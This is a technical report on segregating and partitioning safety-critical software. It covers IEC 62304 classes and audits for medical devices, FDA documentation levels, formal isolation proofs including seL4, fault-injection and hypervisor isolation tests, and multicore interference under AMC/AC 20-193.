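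Suppose, for example, that the checker accepts doses up to 2 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, and a mistake in the calculator produces a dose of 20. The checker rejects it. Now suppose the calculator also sends a label for the treatment, and the checker has reserved 32 bytes of memory for it. If a faulty calculator sends a 200-byte label and the checker copies it without checking its length, the last 168 bytes overwrite whatever is next to the reserved memory.

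The checker may then crash. This stops the treatment if the machine needs an approval before it fires, but if the machine fires unless it receives an objection, the patient gets the 20 gray. The overflow could also do something less visible, such as replacing the stored limit of 2 with a much larger number, so that the checker keeps running and approves the dose.

Running the two components in separate processes would stop the calculator from writing directly to the checker's memory. Neither that nor a separate processor would prevent this overflow, because the checker itself copies the label into memory it is allowed to write to. The checker has to check the label's length before copying it, and the machine has to treat no response from the checker as a refusal.

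If the checker runs in the same software system as the calculator, it reduces the risk but doesn't change the calculator's safety class. If it runs on its own hardware, it could count as an external control and justify a lower class, provided the manufacturer can show that it still works when the calculator sends it something unexpected.

### The evidence that notified bodies expect

Team-NB says that a manufacturer proves segregation by showing that software items have no significant side effects on each other. The word "significant" allows some interference, as CAST's idea of safe protection does in aviation, so the manufacturer must know how much interference each item can tolerate.

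The document describes a common approach in which the manufacturer builds the segregation into the design, analyses how it could fail, and then verifies that it works. For the analysis, Team-NB suggests two established methods. Fault tree analysis starts with a harmful event, such as an overdose, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis takes each part in turn and traces the consequences of its failure.

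For verification, it reproduces advice from David Vogel's 2010 book on medical-device software. Software unrelated to safety must not be able to change safety-related data or software. Safety functions must always run at the correct time. Software items must also not corrupt what they share, such as processor registers and memory-access settings. These points overlap with DO-178C's conditions on memory and processor time, but they are suggestions, and Vogel limited them to foreseeable operating conditions.

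Team-NB also suggests stress tests to check that the class C units still work when shared resources are scarce. For the pump, testers might fill the memory with service records and see whether the flow stays correct. Team-NB warns that if a test shows the software is too slow, hurried changes to speed it up can damage the design and introduce new risks.

IEC 62304 is voluntary in Europe, so a manufacturer can use other evidence to show that its device meets the law. Notified bodies nevertheless treat the standard as the state of the art and compare other evidence with it. Their audits may only sample a manufacturer's work, and Team-NB says a manufacturer cannot conclude from an audit that it complies fully. According to IEC, assessors judge compliance by inspecting the required documents, including the risk management file, and by assessing the processes. A reviewer may therefore read the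 test report for a boundary without observing the test.

### What goes wrong in audits

Johner Institute lists five errors that it says occur regularly, though it gives no figures. Some manufacturers do not segregate their software at all, or have not even identified its components. Others have a well-separated design but have not documented it, and auditors treat an undocumented design as nonexistent.

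A third group documents the segregation without explaining why it works. Boxes on a PowerPoint slide show that someone intended to separate the components, but not which data passes between them or why a fault in one cannot harm the other. Johner Institute finds this explanation missing especially when the components run on the same processor. If the segregation controls a risk, the explanation should also appear in the risk management file.

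The code may also differ from the documents. Developers often give a component a single entry point, called a facade, so that other components use only the functions it offers. A developer under pressure may then add an unplanned function to the facade, and another component may start to depend on it, while the architecture diagram still shows the old boundary.

Finally, Johner Institute says that manufacturers regularly lack test evidence that the segregation works. The tests can be hard to stage, because testers must cause a buffer overflow, crash the software that runs the program, or make a neighbouring system send bad data. In the radiation example, an ordinary test would send the checker a dose of 20 gray and confirm that it refuses, but would not try the label that makes it crash.

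A later change can remove a boundary that has already been tested. According to the introduction to IEC 62304, many field incidents are related to service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates. Team-NB requires a formal change request even for refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does). Refactoring can move a variable into shared memory while every functional test still passes. One manufacturer asked to record safety classes in the architecture document because it worried that a change to the architecture might alter a class without anyone noticing. Team-NB allowed this, on the understanding that the document then becomes part of the risk management file.

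### Segregation and the FDA's documentation levels

The FDA recognises IEC 62304 but does not use its safety classes. Its 2023 guidance on software documentation has two levels, Basic and Enhanced. A submission needs the Enhanced level if a failure of any of the device's software functions could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer must judge this before taking any risk controls into account, so segregation or a mechanical stop added as a risk control cannot lower the level.

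The pump would need Enhanced documentation because of its drug control, no matter how well the manufacturer separated the service record. According to Johner Institute, the FDA allows a separate level for each function, meaning each aspect of the device's intended purpose. But a submission needs the Enhanced level if it contains even one sufficiently dangerous function.

The level also determines only which documents the manufacturer submits to the FDA. Johner Institute points out that the FDA's guidance on software validation covers the whole development process and does not distinguish between levels, so the manufacturer has to create all the documents, including those it does not have to submit. A company that skips the detailed design of a class B item for Europe may therefore have to write it for the United States.

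Segregation matters more in the FDA's guidance on multiple-function devices, which covers products that combine a function under review with others that the FDA does not review, such as a heart monitor that also keeps a calendar. The FDA may still examine whether the calendar could impair the heart monitor. It recommends separating the functions as far as possible. Good separation makes the calendar's effect on the heart monitor easier to assess, but it does not change the documentation level.

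Before 2023, the FDA's scheme was inflexible in the same way. It had three levels of concern, which Team-NB matched with IEC 62304's classes by severity. Team-NB noted that manufacturers could change an IEC class under clause 4.3 but not the FDA's level.

Johner Institute concludes that many arguments over classes B and C are not worth having, because professional developers write a detailed design and test their units anyway, and the discussion can take longer than the lower class saves. Developers also struggle to follow different rules within one system, which makes audit findings more likely. The institute recommends developing all the software to class C and using segregation to reduce risk. That advice suits a new product with a small team better than a product with a lot of existing class A code, which could be expensive to bring up to class C.

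### The draft second edition

The second edition of IEC 62304 would reduce what segregation can achieve, but it is probably years away. Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its first committee draft and was about to issue a second. The institute expected the final draft in 2028 at the earliest and thought publication might slip to 2029, past IEC's forecast of October 2028. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, the Serbian standards body's copy of the IEC project record, also lists the project at the committee-draft stage.

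Critical Software's publication dates are not credible, because the project was still preparing a second committee draft in July. One of its articles announced publication on 12 August 2026, while another version gave early to mid-2027, and both put the start of the final-draft stage in May 2026. Earlier forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2013 Team-NB expected the second edition in 2014 or 2015, and LDRA later suggested 2018. A draft reached a formal vote in 2021, but the project was then withdrawn.

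The current draft merges classes B and C into Level II, so the pump's dressing reminder and drug control would have the same rating. The service record would be at Level I. Separating the reminder from the drug control might still make the pump safer, but it would no longer lower the reminder's rating. Only separating the service record would reduce the work required.

The revision could reduce even that saving. Qualio, a supplier of quality-management software, lists architectural planning for all levels among the revision's aims. Class A items currently need no documented architecture, so a Level I item would have to meet a requirement that does not apply to class A.

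Manufacturers may still be able to distinguish between classes B and C. Under the revision's design specification, the rigour of the methods should suit the product and its risks. A design review, for example, could range from two programmers working together to a formal review. Johner Institute reports that the German committee discussed letting manufacturers describe such differences in their software development plans. A manufacturer could then reintroduce something like classes B and C within Level II, and segregation could again justify less work on the dressing reminder. But the manufacturer would have to defend both the boundary and the reduction in work, because the distinction would come from its own plan.

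## Formal models and proofs of isolation

Neither DO-178C nor IEC 62304 defines isolation mathematically, so developers argue for it by listing what their components share, and such a list can be incomplete. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have written exact definitions of isolation and proved that designs meet them or, in a few cases, that the code of a working kernel does.

### Rushby's criterion

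The first of Rushby's two benchmarks, which he called the Gold Standard, is an ideal system with a separate processor for each partition. A partitioned system should contain faults as well as that ideal would. Engineers can look for hazards by comparing the two, because partitions share something wherever the real system differs from the ideal. The comparison also shows which faults partitioning does not have to protect against, such as a processor failure, which would stop a function even on its own computer.

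His second benchmark, that software in other partitions must have no effect on a partition, is too strict as worded. Flight controls that use an airspeed reading from another partition should behave differently when the reading changes, but under this wording that would be a breach. A workable definition has to allow intended messages and rule out every other effect.

Rushby divided the unwanted effects into two kinds. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, in memory or in transit, and from commanding its private devices. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service another gets from a shared resource, including how fast the resource works and when, how often and for how long the other partition can use it.

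### Separating memory and devices

A memory management unit keeps partitions out of each other's memory, but the partitions still take turns using the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. When the kernel switches partitions, it can save the registers and restore them later. If every partition is sure to finish its work within its turn, the kernel can instead restart each one from a standard state. Some registers may then still hold values from the previous partition, provided the new one never relies on them. This is enough for safety, which requires only that the old values cannot change what the next partition does, but computer-security engineers would reject it because those values might be secret.

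Developers can also protect memory without special hardware. In software fault isolation, a tool examines a program's machine code and inserts a check before any memory access whose address it cannot work out in advance. Rushby cited a reported slowdown of 4%. The tool must process every program, but the method could suit a small self-test that runs beside an autopilot.

One worry about software checks is that radiation could flip a bit in an address after the tool has approved it. Suppose the flight controls share a processor with *n* programs of similar size, and radiation hits each program with probability *p*. If a hit on one program has probability *q* of damaging another, the risk to the flight controls is

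*p* + *n* × *p* × *q* × (1/*n*) = *p*(1 + *q*).

More programs mean more hits, but each stray write is less likely to land on the flight controls, so the number of programs, *n*, cancels out. If *q* is 1%, the risk rises by 1%, which Rushby thought too small to rule out the method. He was more concerned about a flipped bit inside a large memory management unit, which could repeatedly send a partition's accesses to the wrong place. Where designers can choose the hardware, he advised a unit that checks addresses without translating them, because a program could then reach another's memory only if two faults coincided.

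Two partitions can safely read the same sensor value, but a shared device that accepts commands needs a dedicated partition to manage it. The Clementine spacecraft was lost when a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected bus and a device executed it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

### Separating time

The simplest way to separate partitions in time is a fixed schedule. According to Rushby, the schedule protects the running partition only if nothing another partition started can use the processor or memory during that turn. The kernel therefore has to hold back other partitions' interrupts and stop their devices from copying data in the background. The kernel might block a partition's access to its devices for the last few milliseconds of its turn, so that any transfer finishes before the next partition starts.

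Fixed schedules make the system slower to respond to events. If a partition runs for 20 milliseconds in every 100, and the pilot presses a button just after those 20 milliseconds end, the partition cannot react for 80 milliseconds.

The alternative is to run the most urgent task first. In rate-monotonic scheduling, the tasks that repeat most often get the highest priority. Under some simplifying assumptions, every task provably meets its deadline if the total load stays below about 69% of the processor's capacity. However, the proof assumes that tasks keep to their declared running times and frequencies, and a faulty partition may exceed both. The kernel can enforce a quota, such as 20% of the processor's time, but a faulty program might use its quota in thousands of short bursts and force the kernel to keep switching partitions. Rushby suggested counting the time each switch takes against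 the quota of the partition that causes it. Even then, a quota doesn't guarantee that a task gets its time when it needs it.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 to describe computers that keep secrets. If a secret program cannot pass information to a public one, the public program's outputs should be the same whether or not the secret program does anything. The same definition works for safety, with the less critical program in the role of the secret one. Di Vito (1998), in *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics*, a report for NASA, gives the condition in a form equivalent to

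output(run(*w*), *v*) = output(run(purge(*w*, *u*)), *v*).

Here *w* is any sequence of actions by all the programs, and run(*w*) is the state of the machine afterwards. Purge(*w*, *u*) is *w* without program *u*'s actions, and output gives what program *v* can see. If the equation holds for every *w*, *u* cannot interfere with *v*.

In the following invented example, *u* is a maintenance program and *v* is the flight controls. The flawed system has a fault in its memory protection.

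| Action | Isolated system | Flawed system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The flight controls store 5 in cell 20 | The flight controls store 5 in cell 20 |
| 2 | The maintenance program stores 9 in cell 60 | The maintenance program stores 9 in cell 20 |
| 3 | The flight controls send cell 20 to an actuator | The flight controls send cell 20 to an actuator |
| Value sent | 5 | 9 |
| Value sent without action 2 | 5 | 5 |

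The isolated system satisfies the equation for this sequence, and the flawed one violates it by sending 9 instead of 5. If actions 1 and 2 happened in the opposite order, the flight controls would overwrite the 9, and the flawed system would send the correct value. A tester who tried only that order would miss the fault, so the definition covers every sequence.

Noninterference also covers effects that a list of read and write permissions can miss. Rushby gave the example of a file system that requires every file name to be unique. Two programs may have no access to each other's files, but if a fault makes the first create a file with a name the second needs, the second will fail to create its own file, even though the first never wrote to the second's data.

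### Proving it one action at a time

Nobody can check every sequence individually, so the usual proof replaces them with three conditions on single actions. Two states of the machine look the same to the flight controls if they match in everything that belongs to the flight controls or to programs allowed to influence them. The conditions are then:

- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to the flight controls, any action by the flight controls gives the same output in both.
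- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same to the flight controls, they still do after any program takes the same action in both.
- **Local respect:** an action by the maintenance program leaves the state looking the same to the flight controls.

The proof that these conditions are enough compares a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged one, both from the same starting state. When the maintenance program acts, only the full run changes, and local respect ensures that the two still look the same to the flight controls. When another program acts, both runs take the same step, and step consistency keeps them matched. Output consistency then ensures that the flight controls produce the same output at the end of both runs.

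In the flawed system, the write to cell 20 violates local respect, so the developer finds the fault regardless of the order of events. The developer has to check each kind of action, such as a machine instruction or a kernel call, but not every possible sequence of actions. The result holds however long the system runs.

### Di Vito's model

Strict noninterference is too strong for an aircraft computer, where some partitions must influence others. Di Vito therefore returned to the comparison with separate computers and turned it into an equation. For a list of commands *C* and any application *a*,

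purge(trace(*C*), *a*) = trace(purge(*C*, *a*)).

In this formula, purge keeps only the commands or results that belong to *a*, and trace lists the results that the commands produce. On the left, all the applications run on the shared computer, and purge then picks out *a*'s results. On the right, *a* runs alone. If the two sides differ, sharing the computer has changed what *a* does.

Di Vito illustrated the idea with two programs that each read a sensor, add one and send the answer to an actuator. The first reads 7 and should send 8, while the second reads 12 and should send 13. By mistake, both store their answers in the same place. If each program finishes before the other starts, both actuators get the right values. But if the second program runs after the first has stored 8 and before the first has sent it, the first program sends 13. The first program could not turn a reading of 7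 into 13 if it ran alone on a separate computer, so the equation fails.

He wrote the model in PVS, a language and theorem prover from SRI International, and used it to prove partitioning for three simplified designs.

| Design | What partitions share | Supporting lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing, since each resource has one permanent owner | About 10 |
| Shared registers | Resources that the kernel saves and restores at each switch | About 30 |
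| Communication | Messages that pass through kernel services | About 20 |

In the third design, one application's results can depend on another's messages, so running each application alone would give the wrong comparison. Di Vito therefore gave each application its own copy of the machine's resources but kept a single message store for all. The proof shows that messages between two partitions cannot disturb a third partition's resources.

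It does not rule out the kernel mixing up messages while it holds them. To rule that out, Di Vito built another model that separates the kernel's message ports and proved, with five lemmas, that traffic on one port does not affect the others. He noted that the proof shows only that the ports are independent, not that they deliver the right data.

The proofs for the three designs assume that every command uses only the resources assigned to its application. That assumption is false in the example with the shared storage location, so the theorem does not apply there. Di Vito proved that a particular access rule is sufficient if the computer enforces it, but somebody still has to show that the real hardware and kernel enforce it. His model leaves out timing.

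### Proofs about a working kernel

seL4 is an open-source kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have proved properties of the code itself. They use Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The seL4 project lists these main results, though not every version of the kernel has all of them.

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does what the specification describes and nothing else |
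| Binary correctness | The machine code behaves as the C code does |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorisation |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with others' access to resources |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation |
| Correct initialisation | The system starts with the access rights in its written description |

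Integrity is the property closest to what DO-178C requires for memory. The developers prove that the abstract specification has a property such as integrity. They also prove that the C code does only what the specification describes, so the code has the property too.

*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) dates the proof of seL4's functional correctness to 2009, integrity to 2011 and confidentiality to 2013, with versions for newer processors between 2018 and 2024. The kernel's developers reported in 2009 that the first proof ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code, which is one reason to keep a kernel small.

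A proof applies only to particular configurations of the kernel. In 2024, the seL4 project counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and the proofs were for computers that use a single core. A developer who chooses an unverified processor or switches on an unverified feature loses the guarantee, even though most of the code is the same.

The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as its model describes, including the handling of caches. Some of the boot code is unverified. Where there is no binary proof, the compiler must also be correct. The integrity theorem assumes that the system's designers have not given isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules as separate domains.

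### Timing proofs in 2026

A kernel can protect memory perfectly and still cause the flight controls to miss a deadline. *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind much of this work, states that programs of different criticality that share a computer need temporal as well as spatial isolation.

In 2011, researchers calculated a worst-case execution time for the whole of seL4, the first such result for a kernel with memory protection. Developers need this figure because a program may have to wait for the kernel to finish work for another program. But the analysis tool fell out of maintenance, and Arm stopped publishing how long its processors take to execute each instruction. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) conclude that seL4 "lost any hard real-time guarantees". The kernel has also changed so much that the old figures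 no longer apply.

The researchers have adapted another tool, Heptane, which can now analyse the complete kernel for RISC-V, an open processor design, in about three hours. The longest path through the kernel takes 21 million cycles in this analysis, or 21 milliseconds on a 1-gigahertz processor. This figure is not a real bound, because the researchers assumed that every loop runs 10 times, used made-up instruction times and have not yet excluded paths that the kernel can never take. A real bound that long would be disastrous for software with millisecond deadlines.

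To replace the made-up times, they time each part of a processor in simulation, then use a model checker to prove that the part can never take longer than the measured time. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. Some loops walk through lists whose length depends on the system, so their bounds will have to take the configuration into account.

A newer version of seL4, MCS (mixed-criticality systems), gives each program a budget of processor time that the kernel enforces. The seL4 project announced in June 2026 that the firm Proofcraft had proved this version functionally correct on RISC-V, which means the kernel handles budgets as its specification describes. A developer still needs sound execution times to calculate whether the flight controls' budget is large enough.

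Caches cause a subtler problem, because one program's memory use can slow down the next even if the kernel switches between them exactly on schedule. The Sydney group is working on a defence called time protection, in which the kernel divides the large caches between programs, clears the small ones at each switch and then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. The wait has to cover the longest possible switch, so time protection also needs a sound execution-time analysis.

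Much existing hardware cannot fully support time protection. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors his group examined lacked commands to clear some of their internal state. The group now has a RISC-V design with the missing commands, and assumes in its proof that they work correctly.

That proof is unfinished. In the original plan, the kernel's specification would record every memory address the kernel touched. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs, even after some repairs. Many of those proofs relied on nothing changing at points where the new record did. According to the abstract for his seL4 Summit talk (2026), a different approach has removed the main cause of the breakages. The group plans to prove total isolation before it deals with programs that communicate.

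### The separation kernel protection profile

The United States once tried to certify isolation in the kernel separately from the system around it. A separation kernel, which Rushby introduced in 1981, is a small operating-system core that mainly keeps partitions apart except for listed communication channels. In 2007, the National Security Agency published a protection profile for these kernels, a set of security requirements for certification that called for formal methods as well as tests. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system also used in aircraft, gained certification against it in 2008.

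The agency withdrew the profile in 2011, explaining that a kernel's conformance did not by itself give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national-security information. The FAA shows similar caution by approving software only as part of a specific product.

### From a proof to a lower level

A developer who runs Level A flight controls and a Level D maintenance program on a verified configuration of seL4 could cite the proofs as the reason for keeping the maintenance program at Level D. Aviation standards allow this kind of evidence. DO-178B listed formal methods among its alternative methods, and DO-178C has a supplement for them, DO-333.

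For memory protection, the proofs are stronger evidence than tests alone. Testers might attempt thousands of forbidden writes, but the integrity proof covers every sequence of calls that the maintenance program could make to the kernel. Rushby argued that covering every case matters more for software than for physical structures. If a wing holds at two loads, an engineer can usually estimate how it will behave at loads between them, but a program may handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

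The kernel's record supports the proofs. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. It also cites CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time to generate programs that might expose compiler errors, and CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no wrong output code.

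The same record shows that risk remains in unverified code and in the project's assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project has found small defects in those assumptions and in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code. Mature but unverified versions, such as the multicore one, have also had defects. The project keeps this record itself, but it has published results that count against its assumptions as well as those that favour its proofs.

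If the system is configured wrongly, the proofs no longer guarantee isolation, even when the kernel has no faults. The project therefore provides a tool that sets up the system from a written description, with a proof that the result matches. This prevents setup mistakes, but the tool will reproduce any error in the description, such as the wrongly assigned pages in the earlier memory example.

The proofs also assume working hardware, so they do not cover memory tables that radiation corrupts in flight. Proving facts about the processor, as the Sydney group is doing for instruction times, helps with design errors but not physical damage.

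The flight controls must still check the data they receive, because no proof about the kernel can show that a reading is correct. Their developers may also rely on behaviour that the kernel's manual describes but nobody has proved. According to Sison, nobody has yet shown that the specification used in the correctness proof matches the manual's description of the kernel's calls. The hardest calls to verify are those that make a program wait for another program to act, and Sison's group has almost completed proofs for some of these.

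Timing is the most serious gap for this developer. DO-178C requires a component to use the processor only during its scheduled period, and the flight controls need a known limit on every delay. As of October 2026, no published analysis gives that limit for the current version of seL4. The developer would have to establish the limit on the actual computer before using the proofs to justify Level D.

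## Tests and measurements of isolation

Engineers test isolation by deliberately making one component misbehave while they watch the others. Unlike a proof about a kernel, such a test runs on the real processor and configuration, so it can reveal problems that a mathematical model leaves out. But it covers only the faults that engineers thought to try.

### Making a component misbehave

Suppose a maintenance program shares a computer with the flight controls. Engineers test the partitioning by replacing the maintenance program with a test program.

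| Fault | What the test program does | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stray write | Writes to memory that it does not own | The flight controls' code and data stay the same |
| Time overrun | Enters an endless loop just before its turn ends | The flight controls start on time and get their full turn |
| Exhausted resource | Requests memory or message buffers until the system refuses | The flight controls still get everything in their configuration |
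| Flooded channel | Sends messages as fast as it can, some of them malformed | The flight controls reject the bad messages and meet their deadlines |

The tester first runs the system without the fault to see how the flight controls normally behave, and later confirms that each fault happened. If a compiler had removed the stray write as useless code, the flight controls' data would survive even if the memory protection failed.

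A partitioning hypervisor is software that lets several operating systems share a machine by giving each one a fixed share of the hardware. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) compared how five safety and security standards treat isolation, and found that they state general requirements but lack precise guidelines for evaluating a product.

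They proposed a test system to fill this gap. Test partitions send the hypervisor difficult or random requests while regular partitions run realistic work. A monitor checks whether the requests have changed the regular partitions' data or operation. They preferred explicit rules, such as checking a resource's state after each call, to ordinary logs, which are noisy and can miss state changes. Another program generates the tests, restarts the hypervisor when necessary and keeps the records.

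The design combines several techniques because none covers every part of a hypervisor. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or malformed inputs, suits the hypervisor's external interface. Fault injection, which corrupts memory or processor state directly, suits its internal parts. Cesarano and colleagues considered formal proof the most comprehensive method, but too expensive for software above 10,000 to 15,000 lines.

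The paper describes a plan and reports no test results. The monitor uses enough resources that developers must be able to switch it off in the finished product. They would then have to repeat the timing tests without it, because the monitor could slow the partitions.

### Results from two prototypes

Two other studies, also from the University of Naples, did run tests. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, injected faults into Jailhouse, an open-source partitioning hypervisor. They used a Banana Pi, a small board with two Arm Cortex-A7 cores. Linux ran on one core, and FreeRTOS, a real-time operating system, ran about 20 small tasks on the other. In one-minute tests, the researchers imitated brief hardware faults by flipping random bits in the processor's registers while the hypervisor was handling a request.

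The milder tests corrupted one register in every hundred calls to the chosen function. FreeRTOS kept working correctly in most of these tests, but in 30% the fault spread and stopped the whole system. In a few, only the FreeRTOS partition stopped, and the testers could shut it down without harming Linux.

The harsher tests corrupted several registers at once, every 50 calls. When they targeted requests from the Linux side, Jailhouse correctly rejected the requests as invalid and created no partition. When they targeted the second core, Jailhouse created a FreeRTOS partition that did nothing but reported it as running, so a backup that relied on this report would not take over.

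The researchers injected faults far more often than radiation would cause them, so the 30% is not a failure rate for aircraft or cars. They also corrupted the hypervisor itself, not the software in a partition. Their results show what can happen when the isolation mechanism fails, but not whether an uncorrupted Jailhouse would stop a stray write from FreeRTOS.

For downgrading, the more relevant case is a faulty program alongside a working isolation mechanism. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization*, a 2024 survey of kernel isolation, describes such a test. The developers of Nooks, a system that isolates kernel extensions, adapted a tool that imitates programming errors, such as uninitialised variables, and used it to insert these errors into the extensions.

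In the other Naples study, *On Temporal Isolation Assessment in Virtualized Railway Signaling as a Service Systems*, Cotroneo, De Simone and Natella (2022) measured timing in a simplified railway signalling system they built on Xen, a widely used hypervisor. Two copies of a sensor program, called replicas, each sent readings to a voter, which compared them. In a real system, a mismatch could stop the train. The researchers added a virtual machine solely to create a heavy load, and varied which of the computer's eight Intel Xeon processors it could use. They took 35 measurements in each condition. The table gives times in microseconds, without and then with the load.

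| Processors used by the load | Replicas' mean delay | Voter's mean delay | Voter's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of its own | 410 → 503 | 764 → 913 | 44 → 113 |
| Two of its own and two that Xen's control machine used | 392 → 781 | 862 → 1,541 | 65 → 964 |
| Those that the replicas and voter used | 371 → 766 | 750 → 1,571 | 71 → 1,351 |

In the second arrangement, the load used none of the processors that ran the replicas or the voter, but the replicas' mean delay still doubled. Xen's control machine usually handles network traffic for the other virtual machines, so the load on its processors probably delayed their messages. A tester who listed only the replicas' and voter's processors as shared resources would have missed this dependency.

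The standard deviation of the delays grew far more than the mean, reaching 19 times its original value in the last arrangement. Even so, all the mean delays were under 2 milliseconds, while one published requirement for a voting response is between 350 and 500 milliseconds. The researchers did not claim success on that basis, because their voter was much simpler than a real one. They considered the variability the most serious finding.

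### Why a second core weakens the older argument

On a single-core processor, a fixed schedule protects the flight controls well because no other program can run during their turn. A multicore processor runs programs on several cores at once, and the cores usually share a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), the main memory, and the connections between them.

Suppose the flight control software on one core keeps a table of numbers in the shared cache, and a program on another core loads large images that push the table out. The flight control software then has to fetch its numbers from main memory, which is much slower, and its requests may have to queue behind the image program's. The flight control software finishes later, even though the image program has not accessed its data and the memory management unit has correctly allowed every access.

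The cache in this example is an interference channel, which the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines as a platform property that may cause interference between programs. According to the FAA, contention for the connection between cores can also make data arrive at varying times or change the order in which the processor carries out requests.

Processor manufacturers have little reason to prevent these delays. Mutuel, Jean and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems*, a study by the electronics company Thales for the FAA, that a manufacturer sees interference as a performance bottleneck, while an avionics company sees it as a malfunction. They also noted that missing a single deadline can in some cases be catastrophic.

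Multicore processors also require engineers to test an application alongside partitions that use the shared hardware as heavily as a faulty program might. Running it beside empty partitions, which is one way to apply Rockwell Collins's benchmark for partitioning, would hide contention because empty partitions make few demands on the cache or memory.

Costa, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *SP-IMPact*, tested this on a board with four Arm Cortex-A53 cores running at 1.2 gigahertz. The cores share a cache of one mebibyte, about a million bytes. The researchers used a partitioning hypervisor called Bao to run Linux beside a program that occupied the other three cores and repeatedly read or wrote a block of memory. On Linux, they ran standard test programs, including susan-c, which finds corners in images. Susan-c took 4.37 milliseconds without interference and 9.83 milliseconds when the other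 cores were writing to a block as large as the shared cache, a slowdown of

9.83 / 4.37 = 2.25.

The researchers tried block sizes from 32 kibibytes, small enough for a core's private cache, to 4 mebibytes, and counted cache misses, the times when a test program's data was not in the cache. Cache misses and running times both increased with block size, which supports the explanation that competition for the shared cache and memory caused the slowdown.

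### A task with a 10-millisecond window

Suppose a flight-control task takes at most 6 milliseconds when the other cores are idle, and the schedule gives it a window of 10. If programs on the other cores can slow it by a factor of 1.5, it needs

6 × 1.5 = 9 milliseconds,

and finishes with 1 millisecond to spare. If they can slow it by a factor of 2, it needs

6 × 2 = 12 milliseconds,

and misses its deadline. The kernel stops it after 10 milliseconds with 2 milliseconds of work left. The timer protects the next program on that core, but it cannot give the flight controls the time they lost.

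The task can slow down by a factor of at most 10/6, or about 1.67. At the factor of 2.25 that Costa and colleagues measured, it would need 13.5 milliseconds. Their figure does not apply directly to this task, because the slowdown depends on how a program uses memory. A task that keeps all its data in its core's private cache might hardly slow down.

A core that runs several tasks has less room. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) gives the condition for a scheduler that always runs the task with the nearest deadline. Let *C*(*b*, *k*) be a task's worst-case execution time when its core has *b* shares of the memory bandwidth and *k* shares of the cache, and let *T* be the time between its runs. The tasks on a core all meet their deadlines if the sum of

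*C*(*b*, *k*) / *T*

over those tasks is no more than 1. Suppose the 6-millisecond task and another that takes 2 milliseconds each run every 10 milliseconds. Without interference the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so both fit. With a slowdown of 1.5 the sum becomes 1.2, and at least one task can miss a deadline. The pair can tolerate a slowdown of only 1.25.

### What AC and AMC 20-193 require

The authorities took years to agree on how developers should deal with these delays. CAST published its first paper on multicore processors in 2014 and revised it as CAST-32A in 2016, according to *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this material official guidance in AMC 20-193 in January 2022, and the FAA issued the nearly identical AC 20-193 two years later. Both documents refine CAST-32A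 but keep its position.

The guidance applies when a processor has at least two active cores and either the hardware or at least one program on it has Level A, B or C. It is one acceptable way to comply, and a developer may propose another. It exempts interactions between cores that run the same software in step so that the system can compare their results. The guidance assumes each program stays on the core assigned to it at startup. It excludes simultaneous multithreading, in which one physical core runs several streams of instructions at once, because the FAA considers current knowledge of the technique insufficient.

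The central concept is robust time partitioning. A platform has it if the developer has mitigated interference between cores so that no partition uses more than its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are all idle or all busy. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) also mentions the cases where only some of the other cores are busy, so a developer should not assume that the delay is worst when all of them are.

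This definition allows some interference. If 1.5 really is the largest possible slowdown factor, the 6-millisecond task meets the definition because it never needs more than 9 of its 10 milliseconds. Rapita Systems therefore warns that partitioning on a multicore processor does not mean freedom from interference. Such partitioning is closer to CAST's idea of safe protection than to strict protection.

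Robust resource partitioning sets conditions on contamination and hardware failures similar to DO-178C's, and also limits each partition's use of shared resources. A platform has robust partitioning if it has both robust resource partitioning and robust time partitioning. In the guidance, the term "IMA platform" applies only to multicore platforms that have both.

For Levels A and B, developers have to identify the interference channels and verify that their mitigations work. They also have to show that, even in the worst case, the programs' total demand stays within what the hardware can supply. For example, three programs that each average 2 gigabytes a second put an average load of 6 on a connection that can carry 10. If all three peak at 4 gigabytes a second at the same time, their total of 12 overloads the connection.

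Developers who show robust partitioning can test each application separately and work out its worst-case execution time without running the others. Otherwise, they must test the applications together on the actual processor in the final configuration, analyse each one's worst-case execution time and confirm it by a test with everything running. Even without robust partitioning, a component can be tested separately if the developer shows that the interference affecting it is mitigated or ruled out by the design.

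Without robust partitioning, a developer who updates one of six applications on a platform may have to repeat timing tests on the five unchanged ones, because the new version may use the memory differently.

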